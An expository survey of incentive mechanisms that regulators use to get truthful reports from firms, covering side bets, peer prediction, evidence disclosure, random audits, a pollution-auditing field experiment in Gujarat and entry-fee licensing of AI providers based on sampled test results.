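*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) uses bets to elicit only the part of an agent's information that matters to others. In the first stage, agents report their signals about a state that affects everyone, such as future demand, and receive rewards that depend on one another's reports. The designer then publishes the probability of each state given all the reports. Agents can now work out what each alternative is worth to them without knowing anything more about the others. Values have become private, so VCG payments work in the second stage.

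Such payments help in the auction where a licence is worth $p_i + c_i + c_j$ to firm $i$. With independent signals, no mechanism could reliably give the licence to the firm with the higher $p$. Suppose instead that each firm's $c$ is either 0.2 or 0.6, that the two match with probability 0.8 whatever a firm's own $c$ is, and that the $p$'s are independent of everything else. The regulator asks each firm for its $c$, settles a side bet on whether the reports match, and publishes them. It then holds a second-price auction. Each firm bids what the licence is worth to it, and the firm with the higher $p$ wins. A firm that reported 0.2 instead of 0.6 would lower its rival's bid by 0.4, so it could save at most that much. A bet that pays 0.14 on a match and costs 0.56 otherwise is enough to deter this misreport.

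The rewards can be smaller if a single report has little effect on the published probabilities. McLean and Postlewaite define an agent's informational size as the smallest number $\varepsilon$ such that, whatever its signal and whatever lie it tells, it thinks the probability of changing the published distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. (The change in the distribution is the sum of the changes in the states' probabilities.)

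In their example, three buyers compete for an object whose value depends on which of two equally likely states holds. Each buyer has a signal about the state, and the signals' errors are independent. A buyer receives a reward if its report agrees with the majority. If the state changes the object's value to any buyer by at most 1, a lie can lower the price by no more than it changes the published probability of a state. The last column of the table gives a reward large enough to deter lying.

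| Accuracy of each signal | Informational size | Average change in probability after a lie | Honest buyer in the majority | Liar in the majority | Sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 79% | 63% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 91% | 27% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 99% | 3% | 0.031 |

When signals are more accurate, a lie is less likely to have much effect, because the other two buyers usually agree on the state, and it is more likely to put the liar in the minority. McLean and Postlewaite prove in general that arbitrarily small rewards suffice if every agent's informational size is small enough relative to how much its beliefs vary with its signal. To set the reward in this example, the regulator only needs a lower bound on the signals' accuracy. If it knows that the signals are at least 90% accurate, a reward of 0.36 is enough.

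*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) extends the two-stage mechanism to cases such as radio spectrum, where firms' transmissions interfere with each other. Each firm knows how much interference would cost it in each state, but all are unsure about future regulation. The rewards may leave the government with a deficit, which shrinks to zero as the number of firms and objects grows.

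If a company is the only one that has tested its product, it is informationally large, because no one can determine what it found from other agents' reports. Small rewards are therefore more realistic when many firms have studied the same question, such as the toxicity of a common ingredient.

### Peer prediction and cheap signals

Peer prediction methods score people's reports against other people's reports, typically to encourage careful work. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting. If everyone else grades by length, a student who wants to match them should do the same.

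Some peer-prediction methods are designed so that every agent does at least as well in the honest equilibrium as in any other. Gao and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when agents can observe more than one signal. For every method that requires no knowledge of how the signals are distributed and works for any group of three or more agents, there are situations in which all agents would be better off coordinating on a signal that takes no effort to observe than honestly reporting one that does. The proof gives both signals the same joint distribution, so agents earn the same rewards for reporting either one but save effort by reporting the first.

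Occasional checks against the truth can solve this problem. Suppose unchecked reports earn a fixed fee, and careful work costs a laboratory 1 but raises its average pay by 10 if the regulator checks the report. Careful work is then worthwhile when the regulator checks at least 10% of reports, whatever the other laboratories do.

Suppose the regulator instead pays 5 for each unchecked report that matches another laboratory's. Careful reports match 80% of the time, but reports based on the cheap signal always match. If everyone relies on the cheap signal, each laboratory earns an extra 1 per unchecked report and saves the cost of careful work. The regulator must check at least 18% of reports for the laboratories to be as well off when all are careful. Gao and colleagues prove that if agents would prefer to coordinate on the cheap signal when effort is free and nobody checks, adding peer prediction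 to checks never lowers the checking rate needed. Under mild assumptions, this condition holds for all the peer-prediction methods they knew of. They also report that a system based only on checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

Firms that want a favourable decision have even more reason to coordinate. In the first side bet, if both firms always report a good result, each wins one third every time. They need no agreement, because once one firm always reports a good result, the other does best to do the same. When the results match with probability only 0.51, the bet is larger and each firm wins 24.5 this way, so collusion is also more profitable. If the firms fund one another's winnings, they cannot profit from the bets as a group, but they may still get the decision they want.

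### Firms that cannot bear large losses

To deter a lie that would gain a firm 1, the prize and the penalty in the side bet must add up to 1.67 if honest results match with probability 0.8, and to 50 if they match with probability 0.51. If the probability is 0.51 and firms can lose at most 5, the prize must be 45, and the bet costs the regulator an average of 20.5 per honest firm. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof by Robert that full extraction of the surplus fails if buyers are risk-averse or have limited liability. Danau and Vinella (2016) identify conditions under which the ideal outcome is still possible with limited liability.

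Johnson and colleagues suggest that the designer could pay all the rewards itself and recover the money through entry fees like those of Crémer and McLean. But such fees are also bets on other agents' reports, so a firm with little money might still be unable to pay them.

### What the regulator must know about beliefs

The side bet works only if the regulator knows roughly what the firms believe about each other, knowledge that ex post implementation was meant to make unnecessary. Lopomo and colleagues consider a designer who knows only that each type's belief lies in a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. They find that full extraction is still possible if these sets are small, but not if they are large.

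Suppose the regulator knows only that the firms put the probability of a match between 0.7 and 0.9. A bet that pays 0.75 on a match and costs 1.75 otherwise deters a firm from misreporting for a gain of 1 throughout this range. The regulator pays an honest firm between 0 and 0.5 on average. But if the range included 0.5, a firm with a good result and a firm with a bad one could have the same belief about their rival, and no bet could separate them.

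With continuous results, neighbouring signals produce almost the same beliefs, so even slight uncertainty makes the credal sets overlap. This is why the 2012 theorem on locally robust implementation is so much more negative. Jehiel and colleagues let payments depend on agents' beliefs and note that a logarithmic score can elicit them. But if firms with slightly different results can hold the same belief, eliciting that belief doesn't reveal a firm's results.

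Larger payments do not solve this problem. Suppose the regulator assumes that a firm with result $s$ expects its rival's result to be $0.5s$ on average, but the firm actually expects it to be 0.05 higher. If the payments are large enough to outweigh nearly all its other concerns, the firm reports $s + 0.1$, the result that best fits its belief. If the correlation were weaker and the regulator assumed an average of $0.1s$, the same 0.05 difference would lead the firm to report $s + 0.5$.

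Past data can help the regulator estimate how results are correlated. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who can sample from the distribution of buyers' values does not need to know it in advance or take many samples. But the buyers must still know the distribution. A firm that has misjudged its rivals will respond to the bet according to its own beliefs, even if the regulator has estimated the correlation correctly.

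## Test results that can be withheld or audited

In the models so far, an agent could send any report, whatever its true results were. Real test results often come as documents, such as laboratory certificates, which a firm can withhold but cannot easily forge. A regulator may also be able to rerun a test and punish a firm whose report was false. Both limits on lying make honest reporting easier to achieve, and some schemes that use them need no payments.

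### Why silence looks bad

Suppose a firm has a certified safety score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely. The regulator knows the firm has a score, and lets the firm sell more when it expects a higher score. The firm can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot alter it.

If every firm stayed silent, the regulator would expect a score of 0.5, so a firm with 0.8 would do better by showing its certificate. The regulator would then expect a silent firm to have 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5, so a firm with 0.5 would show its certificate too. Only firms with 0.2 would gain nothing from disclosure, and the regulator would correctly infer a score of 0.2 from silence.

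Economists call this argument unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of it in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman and a buyer, and also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. His proof covers any number of test results. A firm can always show everything it has, so in equilibrium the regulator's estimate of a firm is never below the truth. But the estimates must be right on average, so they cannot be above the truth either.

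Certificates would also solve the running example, in which a regulator wants to license a product whenever its usefulness $p$ exceeds its harm $h$. The regulator can refuse every application without certificates for both. Firm A shows $p = 0.5$ and $h = 0.4$ and gets its licence. Firm B can only show $p = 0.8$ and $h = 0.9$, so the regulator refuses. Because B cannot copy A's certificates, the regulator can tell the two firms apart, which it could not do with any fee.

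A regulator can implement any decision rule, even if values are interdependent, when every firm is known to hold certificates for all its results and the regulator can punish any firm that leaves one out. This becomes harder when a firm has an excuse for a missing result.

### Firms that may have nothing to show

In 1985 Ronald Dye studied firms that may have no result to disclose. Suppose the safety test fails to produce a score a quarter of the time, and a firm cannot prove that this happened. The firm is then equally likely to have no score, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A firm with 0.2 now stays silent, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from a firm without a score. The regulator expects 0.5 from a firm without a score, so it values a silent firm at 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5. The firm with 0.2 therefore gains 0.15, and the firm without a score loses 0.15.

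Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the general formula. If $v$ is the firm's true score, the regulator reads silence as the number $v^*$ that solves

$$v^* = E\,[\,v \mid \text{the firm has no result, or } v \leq v^*\,] .$$

Firms with scores above $v^*$ disclose them, and the rest stay silent. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and 10% of firms have no score, $v^*$ is 0.24, so almost a third of all firms stay silent. Even if only 1% of firms have no score, those with scores below 0.09 stay silent.

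A regulator can remove the excuse that a test was never run by making the test compulsory, or by making firms register each test before they run it. Milgrom's result depends on the buyer knowing whether the seller has withheld anything. He points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

### Choosing which tests to show

A firm can also mislead with true results if it picks the best ones. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the seller's $N$ results, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller shows the $k$ best. The buyer's estimates are right on average, because he assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one he sees, but he learns less than he would from all $N$. Suppose a firm has two independent results, each uniform between 0 and 1, and can show only one. If it shows 0.8, the regulator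 expects the other to be 0.4 and the total to be 1.2, but can't tell whether the firm's other result is 0.7 or 0.1.

Selective reporting makes test results even less informative if the regulator does not know how many tests the firm ran, a case that Milgrom leaves for later work. Suppose half of all products are safe. A safe product passes a certain test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. If the firm can run the test only once, a pass raises the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 82%. If the firm can secretly run the test ten times and show one pass, an unsafe product will produce at least one pass 89% of the time, so the pass raises the probability only to 53%. Asking for more passes does not help if further runs are free and unlimited.

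### Reports that only some firms can send

Hiding a certificate is one example of a report that only some firms can send. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies the general case, where the set of reports an agent can send depends on its true signal. It shows that the revelation principle then holds only if these sets satisfy a certain condition.

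Suppose a product is of low, medium or high quality, and a firm can exaggerate by one grade without being found out, but not by two. All firms want a licence, and the regulator wants to license only medium- and high-quality products. If it licenses every firm that reports medium or high, firms with low-quality products will report medium. No rule can make all firms report honestly and still license only the medium- and high-quality products, and all of them.

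The regulator can make every decision correctly by licensing only firms that report "high", even though some reports will be false. Firms with medium products will exaggerate and get licences, while firms with low products can exaggerate only as far as "medium" and will be refused.

The usual proof of the revelation principle fails here. In that proof, the designer treats an honest report of "medium" as if the firm had said "high". But a firm with a low product can also say "medium", and would then get an outcome it could not get before.

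Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules out such cases by requiring that if type 1 can pass for type 2, and type 2 can pass for type 3, then type 1 can also pass for type 3. Certificates that firms can withhold but not forge meet this condition, because a firm that can imitate another by leaving out some documents can imitate a third by leaving out more. The condition fails when firms can exaggerate only slightly. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest in *Implementation with partial verification* that the condition may be too restrictive, so they also study rules that reach the intended outcome through untruthful reports.

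Designing such rules can be hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if there are only two possible decisions and all types have the same preferences.

### Mechanisms with evidence

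Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that agents can present all the evidence they have, with no limit on time or the number of documents. A new form of the revelation principle then holds, so the designer can restrict attention to mechanisms in which every agent reports its type honestly and hands over all its evidence.

The model has a designer who cannot use payments, such as a dean who has one job to give to one of several departments. Each agent's type is independent of the others', and values are private. In the simplest case everyone wants the job, but the model also covers types with exactly opposite preferences. The designer's payoff is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, and each agent's weight depends on that agent's type.

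Under these assumptions, at least one optimal mechanism uses no lotteries and makes honesty optimal for each agent regardless of the other agents' types and reports. This honesty guarantee is stronger than the ex post standard. The designer also gains nothing from committing to a rule in advance, because a game in which the designer responds to the evidence without such a commitment has an equilibrium with the same outcome.

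Commitment could help only by separating types that the designer would otherwise treat alike. Types better than the group's average would like to be separated but lack the evidence. Types worse than average may have evidence, but they would show it only for a reward, and the designer wants to find them in order to give them less.

For example, suppose two firms compete for one licence. The value to society of licensing a firm is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Firm 1 has proof of its value with probability 0.9, and firm 2 with probability 0.5. The formula above gives an expected value of 0.24 for firm 1 if it is silent and 0.41 for firm 2. The best rule is to license firm 2 unless firm 1 proves a value above 0.41, in which case the licence goes to the firm that proves the higher value. Firm 2 has an advantage because it is less likely to have proof, so its silence is weaker evidence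 of a low value.

If the regulator commits to this rule, firm 2 can safely reveal a value of 0.1, because the regulator will ignore it. Without commitment, firm 2 would hide the bad result and the regulator would assume its value was 0.41. The same firm wins either way. The regulator has to know how likely each firm is to have proof, but the firms don't need to know anything about each other.

An agent's type can be a list of any length in this model, so the theorem applies even when an agent has several test results. But it does not show how evidence would help in the interdependent environments covered by the 2006 impossibility theorem.

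### Random checks and fines

If firms can forge results, a regulator can still check some of them. Let $G$ be what a firm gains from a lie, $d$ the probability that the regulator detects it, and $F$ the firm's total loss if it does, including the loss of whatever the lie had gained. The lie does not pay if

$$d\,F \;\geq\; G .$$

In the running example, a firm whose product should be refused could gain at most 0.8 from a licence. If the regulator retests one application in five, a total penalty of 4, such as revoking the licence and adding a fine of 3.2, deters every lie. Honest firms pay nothing, and the regulator needs to know only an upper limit on the gain, not how the results are distributed or what the firms believe. However, if a firm can lose at most 1, the regulator has to retest at least 80% of applications.

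Errors in the retest make deterrence more expensive. If the regulator wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability $e$, that firm expects to lose $eF$, and the condition becomes $(d - e)F \geq G$. The regulator may also miss small lies. A firm with a usefulness of 0.80 and a harm of 0.81 needs to shave only slightly more than 0.01 off its harm score, and few retests are that precise. Fortunately, a wrong decision so close to the border costs society very little. (The next section looks at the statistical errors that arise when a regulator tests AI models on samples.)

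### One check for several results

The regulator can deter lying without checking every result. If a firm reports $n$ results and the regulator then picks one at random to retest, it detects any single lie with probability $1/n$. A penalty of $n$ times the possible gain is then enough to deter lying. With two results, the regulator in the running example could retest one per application and set a total penalty of 1.6. If it always retested usefulness, firms could lie about harm without risk.

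In some cases, one check is enough to elicit the truth without any fine. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) considers a job candidate who wants an employer to think highly of several skills, when the employer can test only one. The employer can influence the candidate's rewards only through what it learns.

Suppose a firm wants the regulator to believe that the sum of its two results is as high as possible. The regulator asks for both results and checks one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the reported total. If the check fails, the regulator assumes that both results are zero. A firm with results of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.8 by reporting honestly. If it reports 0.6 and 0.9, the regulator checks the false result 60% of the time, and the firm gets nothing. It gets 1.5 the other 40% of the time, for an average of 0.6.

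In general, a lying firm's average payoff is the sum of only the results it reported truthfully, so it can never gain by lying. Carroll and Egorov prove that no other checking probabilities work when the payoff is a sum. The scheme does not depend on how the results are distributed, and it still works if firms dislike risk.

A firm could lose everything because of a small measurement error, but Carroll and Egorov have a gentler version in which the firm chooses the probability of each result being checked. The regulator then uses the ratio of those probabilities to infer the result it did not check. The same firm, with results of 0.6 and 0.2, should ask for the first to be checked with probability 0.75. If the regulator checks it and finds 0.6, it infers that the other result is a third as large, or 0.2. If the firm asks for equal probabilities instead, the regulator infers a total of 1.2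 when it checks the first result and 0.4 when it checks the second. The average is still the true total of 0.8, so the firm gains nothing. A small measurement error now changes the regulator's estimate only slightly.

One check without a fine is not enough when the results complement each other. Suppose a product is only as safe as the weaker of its two results. A firm with results of 1 and 0 gets nothing by being honest, so it will claim 1 and 1 unless the regulator is certain to check the second result. A firm with 0 and 1 will do the same unless the regulator is certain to check the first. The regulator cannot guarantee both with one check, so it also needs a fine. The same applies to a licence that requires a product to pass two separate tests.

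### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All these schemes assume that the checker is honest. But regulators often rely on outside auditors whom the firms choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The auditors visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings they reported.

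The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
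- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but in the repeat readings 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% in the repeat readings.

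The new system removed most of the false reports. The table shows the percentage of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, minus the percentage that the repeat readings found to be within it.

| Pollutants | Old system | New system | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 28.8 | 5.4 | −23.4 |
| Five water pollutants | 27.3 | 10.7 | −16.6 |
| Three air pollutants | 31.1 | −3.4 | −34.5 |

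The small negative figure for air could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues show the pattern of false readings separately only for particulates. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 73% under the old one. Only 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range, so some auditors were still inventing figures.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement.

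About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the 0.05 reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the overall effect comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

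The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was below 50%. In the deterrence condition, honest audits raised the probability of detection for every plant, but the penalty was large only for the worst polluters.

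### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees, repeat readings or accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks.

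Only the bonuses have some separate evidence, because they began a year later than the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses started. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at that point. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, when inaccuracy carried no explicit penalty, perhaps because they feared losing future work.

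The bonus formula also had a weakness. It averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the repeat readings across pollutants, so an auditor could in principle offset a reading that was too low for one pollutant with one that was too high for another. Averaging the absolute differences would have prevented this.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about \$1,300 per plant and produced benefits of \$7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

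## Licensing AI providers on sampled evidence

A regulator of AI models often cannot inspect their weights or training data. It can send a model prompts and score the answers, but the scores depend partly on luck, so bad models sometimes pass and good ones sometimes fail. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when licences based on such samples can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and still attract every compliant one. Their regulator charges an entry fee and relies on each provider to decide whether entering is worth the fee, given what it knows about its model. The regulator never asks providers for their own test results.

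### An entry fee and a menu of licences

The approach comes from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), which gives an example about drug trials. Suppose a trial costs \$10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth \$100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose \$5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth \$1 billion, the same company expects to gain \$40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

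Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to simplified versions of the American drug regulator's rules, assuming trial costs of \$50 million and an approval worth as much as \$10 billion. If approval requires two successful trials, a company testing a placebo loses money on average. If one success out of two is enough, its expected profit is \$444 million.

In the version for AI, a provider pays a fee $C$ and picks a licence from a menu. The regulator then samples the model's behaviour. If it observes the evidence $z$, the licence lets the provider earn up to $\pi(z)$, which is never negative and never more than a cap $R$. The provider knows the probability distribution $P$ from which its evidence comes, and the regulator's rules class every such distribution as compliant or non-compliant. The regulator has two aims:

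- Obedience: if $P$ is non-compliant, $E_P[\pi(z)] \leq C$ for every licence on the menu.
- Feasibility: if $P$ is compliant, $E_P[\pi(z)] > C$ for at least one licence.

A menu that achieves both produces what Singh and colleagues call a perfect market outcome. (A provider that would only break even stays out.)

Suppose the fee is 15, the cap is 250, and a compliant model must answer more than 90% of a certain kind of prompt safely. The regulator could offer a licence worth 16.67 if the model passes on one randomly chosen prompt and nothing if it fails. A provider with a pass rate of 0.92 expects 15.33 and enters, while one with a rate of 0.85 expects 14.17 and stays out. As in the earlier drug trial on one patient, a single result is enough because the provider already knows its pass rate. Repeated attempts don't help a noncompliant provider, because it pays the fee each time.

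Bates and colleagues point out that when providers dislike risk, obedience is easier to achieve and feasibility is harder. A bad provider then has even less reason to enter, but a good one may also decline to risk 15 for an average gain of 0.33.

### Which rules a menu can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.5 that a menu can achieve both aims if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set (closed and convex). Convexity requires any random mixture of non-compliant models to count as non-compliant too.

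The condition is necessary because the distributions that a menu excludes always form a closed, convex set. If a provider sends half of its users' requests to model A and half to model B, its expected revenue under any licence is halfway between the expected revenues of A and B. So if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, which makes the set convex. The set is closed because if every distribution in a convergent sequence gives an expected revenue of at most $C$, so does the limit.

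The other direction uses the separation argument that also lies behind Crémer and McLean's bets. If $Q$ is a compliant distribution outside a closed convex set, there is a function $h$ of the evidence whose average is higher under $Q$ than under any distribution in the set. Let $\mu_0$ be the highest average of $h$ that a non-compliant provider can reach. The regulator can then offer the licence

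$$\pi_Q(z) = C + \alpha\,[\,h(z) - \mu_0\,] ,$$

with $\alpha$ positive but small enough to keep the revenue between 0 and $R$. Non-compliant providers expect at most $C$ from it, and a provider with distribution $Q$ expects more. The menu contains one such licence for every compliant distribution.

Many rules require a single score to reach a minimum. Apart from a technical continuity requirement, a menu can enforce every possible minimum if and only if a mixture never scores higher than its best component. Average accuracy has this property, but accuracy on the group of users that a model serves worst does not, because mixing two models that each fail a different group can produce a higher worst-group accuracy than either model has alone.

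### Two tests and a mixture

Regulators often want a model to pass several tests. Suppose there are two, each requiring a pass rate of at least 0.9, and each piece of evidence is the result on one prompt drawn at random from either test. Model A has pass rates of 0.99 and 0.85 on the two tests, and model B has pass rates of 0.85 and 0.99. Neither complies. But a provider that routes each request to A or B with equal probability has a pass rate of 0.92 on both tests, so it complies.

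Any licence based on one prompt that gives the mixture an expected profit also gives one to A or B. The same problem affects an honest provider with a single model that scores 0.92 on both tests, because its evidence has the same distribution as the mixture's. The models that fail test 1 form a convex set, as do the models that fail test 2, but the non-compliant set is the union of the two, which is not convex. Singh and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can enforce every item on a checklist separately may be unable to enforce them together.

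They suggest two remedies. The regulator can prohibit the convex hull of the non-compliant set, which adds every mixture of prohibited models. In this example, the hull contains all models whose two pass rates add up to 1.9 or less. Alternatively, the regulator can require a minimum for an average of the scores.

| Service | Test 1 | Test 2 | Above 0.9 on both | Outside the convex hull | Average above 0.9 |
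|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.85 | no | no | yes |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.99 | no | no | yes |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.92 | 0.92 | yes | no | yes |
| A stronger model | 0.97 | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |

Prohibiting the hull excludes all bad models but also some good ones. If compliant models were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 on both tests, half of them would be excluded. Regulating the average admits A and B, and even a model that always passes one test but passes the other only 81% of the time. In this example, the remedies differ only in the average they require, since prohibiting the hull is the same as requiring an average above 0.95.

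In practice, providers can easily mix models. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, note that providers can route requests to different models without telling customers, who see only the answers. Providers usually have a financial reason to do so. In the agent benchmark they analyse, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run.

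### More than one prompt

The checklist problem is much less serious if the regulator bases each licence on many prompts. In *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023) discuss a 1955 theorem by Kraft that is closely related to the one on licences. They observe that the single data point in such results can be a batch of $n$ draws. The convexity condition then applies to the distributions of whole batches. If a provider routes each request separately, its batch distribution is not an average of its models' batch distributions.

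For example, model A passes two prompts in a row from test 1 with probability 0.980, and model B does so with probability 0.723. The average is 0.851, but the even mixture passes both prompts with probability $0.92^2$, or 0.846. A licence that depends on pairs of results can therefore treat the mixture differently from A and B.

Two prompts from each test are enough to enforce this checklist exactly. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the results of two prompts from the same test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then the product $(a_1 - 0.92)(a_2 - 0.92)$ equals, on average, the squared distance between the model's pass rate and 0.92. A licence can pay less as this distance grows on either test, so that only models close to 0.92 on both can profit. The menu needs one such licence for every compliant pair of pass rates. The gains are tiny, however, and the mixture would expect a profit of only about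 0.02% of the fee.

A longer exam gives good providers a much stronger reason to enter. Suppose the licence is worth 250 if the model passes at least 916 of 1,000 prompts on each test, and nothing otherwise. A provider with a pass rate of 0.9 or less on either test qualifies less than 5% of the time, so its expected payoff is at most about 12 and it stays out. The mixture qualifies about half the time, for an expected payoff of 124. Some compliant providers still stay out, since a pass rate of 0.905 on both tests gives an expected payoff of only 4.

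The regulator may not want to license the mixture, because users whose requests resemble test 2 would get model A half the time. But the regulator can't distinguish the mixture from a single model with the same two pass rates, however many pass-or-fail results it collects from random prompts. To exclude the mixture, it has to exclude that model too or find out how the provider routes requests.

### The betting licence

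Singh and colleagues show that an all-or-nothing licence like the exam is equivalent to a statistical test. Non-compliant providers may pass with probability at most $C/R$, which is 6% if the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. Their betting licence instead lets the provider's permitted revenue grow or shrink with each result. After $n$ prompts, it is

$$\pi_n = \min\left\{\, C \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(h(z_i) - \tau)\bigr),\; R \,\right\} .$$

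Here $h(z_i)$ is the score on prompt $i$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for the average score. The provider chooses the stake $\lambda_i$ before it sees the result. The stake cannot be negative, so the provider can bet only that its model is good. The stake also cannot be large enough to make the revenue negative.

If the provider's average score is at or below the bar, each factor in the product averages at most 1, so the provider's expected revenue never exceeds the fee, whatever stakes it chooses. If its average score is above the bar, a small enough stake makes the product grow over time, and the revenue eventually reaches the cap.

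With pass-or-fail prompts and a bar of 0.9, the stakes that make revenue grow fastest in the long run have these effects:

| Pass rate | Revenue multiplied by, after a pass | Revenue multiplied by, after a fail | Prompts needed to grow from 15 to 250 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1,190 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 40 |

If a provider with a pass rate of 0.85 copied the stakes in the top row, its expected revenue would fall to 4.9 after 100 prompts.

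The regulator needs to know the bar and the range of possible scores, but not every non-compliant distribution. For a checklist of two tests, it can run a separate bet on each test and use the smaller of the two results. A provider that fails either test then expects at most $C$, and one that passes both will reach the cap after enough prompts.

A provider might try to stop the testing after a lucky streak. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) determine which contracts still deter bad entrants. If the provider receives its reward at the end, a contract does so exactly when a bad provider's expected reward is at most the fee under every stopping rule. The betting licence meets this condition, so the probability that a bad provider's revenue ever grows from 15 to 250 is at most 6%.

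Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards to arrive in stages, as when a regulator gradually widens a product's market. If a bad provider's chance of reaching a given multiple of its stake is at most one over that multiple, the regulator can limit the revenue a bad provider expects from each stage. With a fee of 15, for example, the regulator could allow revenue of 75 when the product of the factors first reaches 10, and another 150 when it first reaches 20. A bad provider would expect at most 7.5 from each stage, or 15 in total, so it would not expect to profit after paying the fee.

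Continued testing is useful because a model can change after it is licensed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined AI providers' terms and documentation and found no contract guaranteeing that a particular model will stay the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes, which happen a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. Velasevic and colleagues apply a related method to customers' contracts. They tie the provider's payment to a running statistical test, so that the provider has no reason to substitute a cheaper model, no matter when the customer decides to leave.

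### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues tested their licences on simulated data and on an image dataset. One simulation has three possible outcomes and three prohibited distributions over them: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider mixes these equally, so each outcome has a probability of one third. A regulator that tests only against the three listed distributions grants the mixture a licence. A regulator that tests against the whole credal set does not grant one, and the provider stays out.

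The mixture gets a licence because the data correctly show that it differs from each of the three prohibited distributions. Each draw favours it over any one of them by only about 0.26% on average, but the evidence adds up over many draws. The simulation therefore reveals a gap in the regulator's prohibitions. Closing this gap makes sense only if the regulator wants to exclude every provider whose outcomes are equally likely, including those that did not mix anything.

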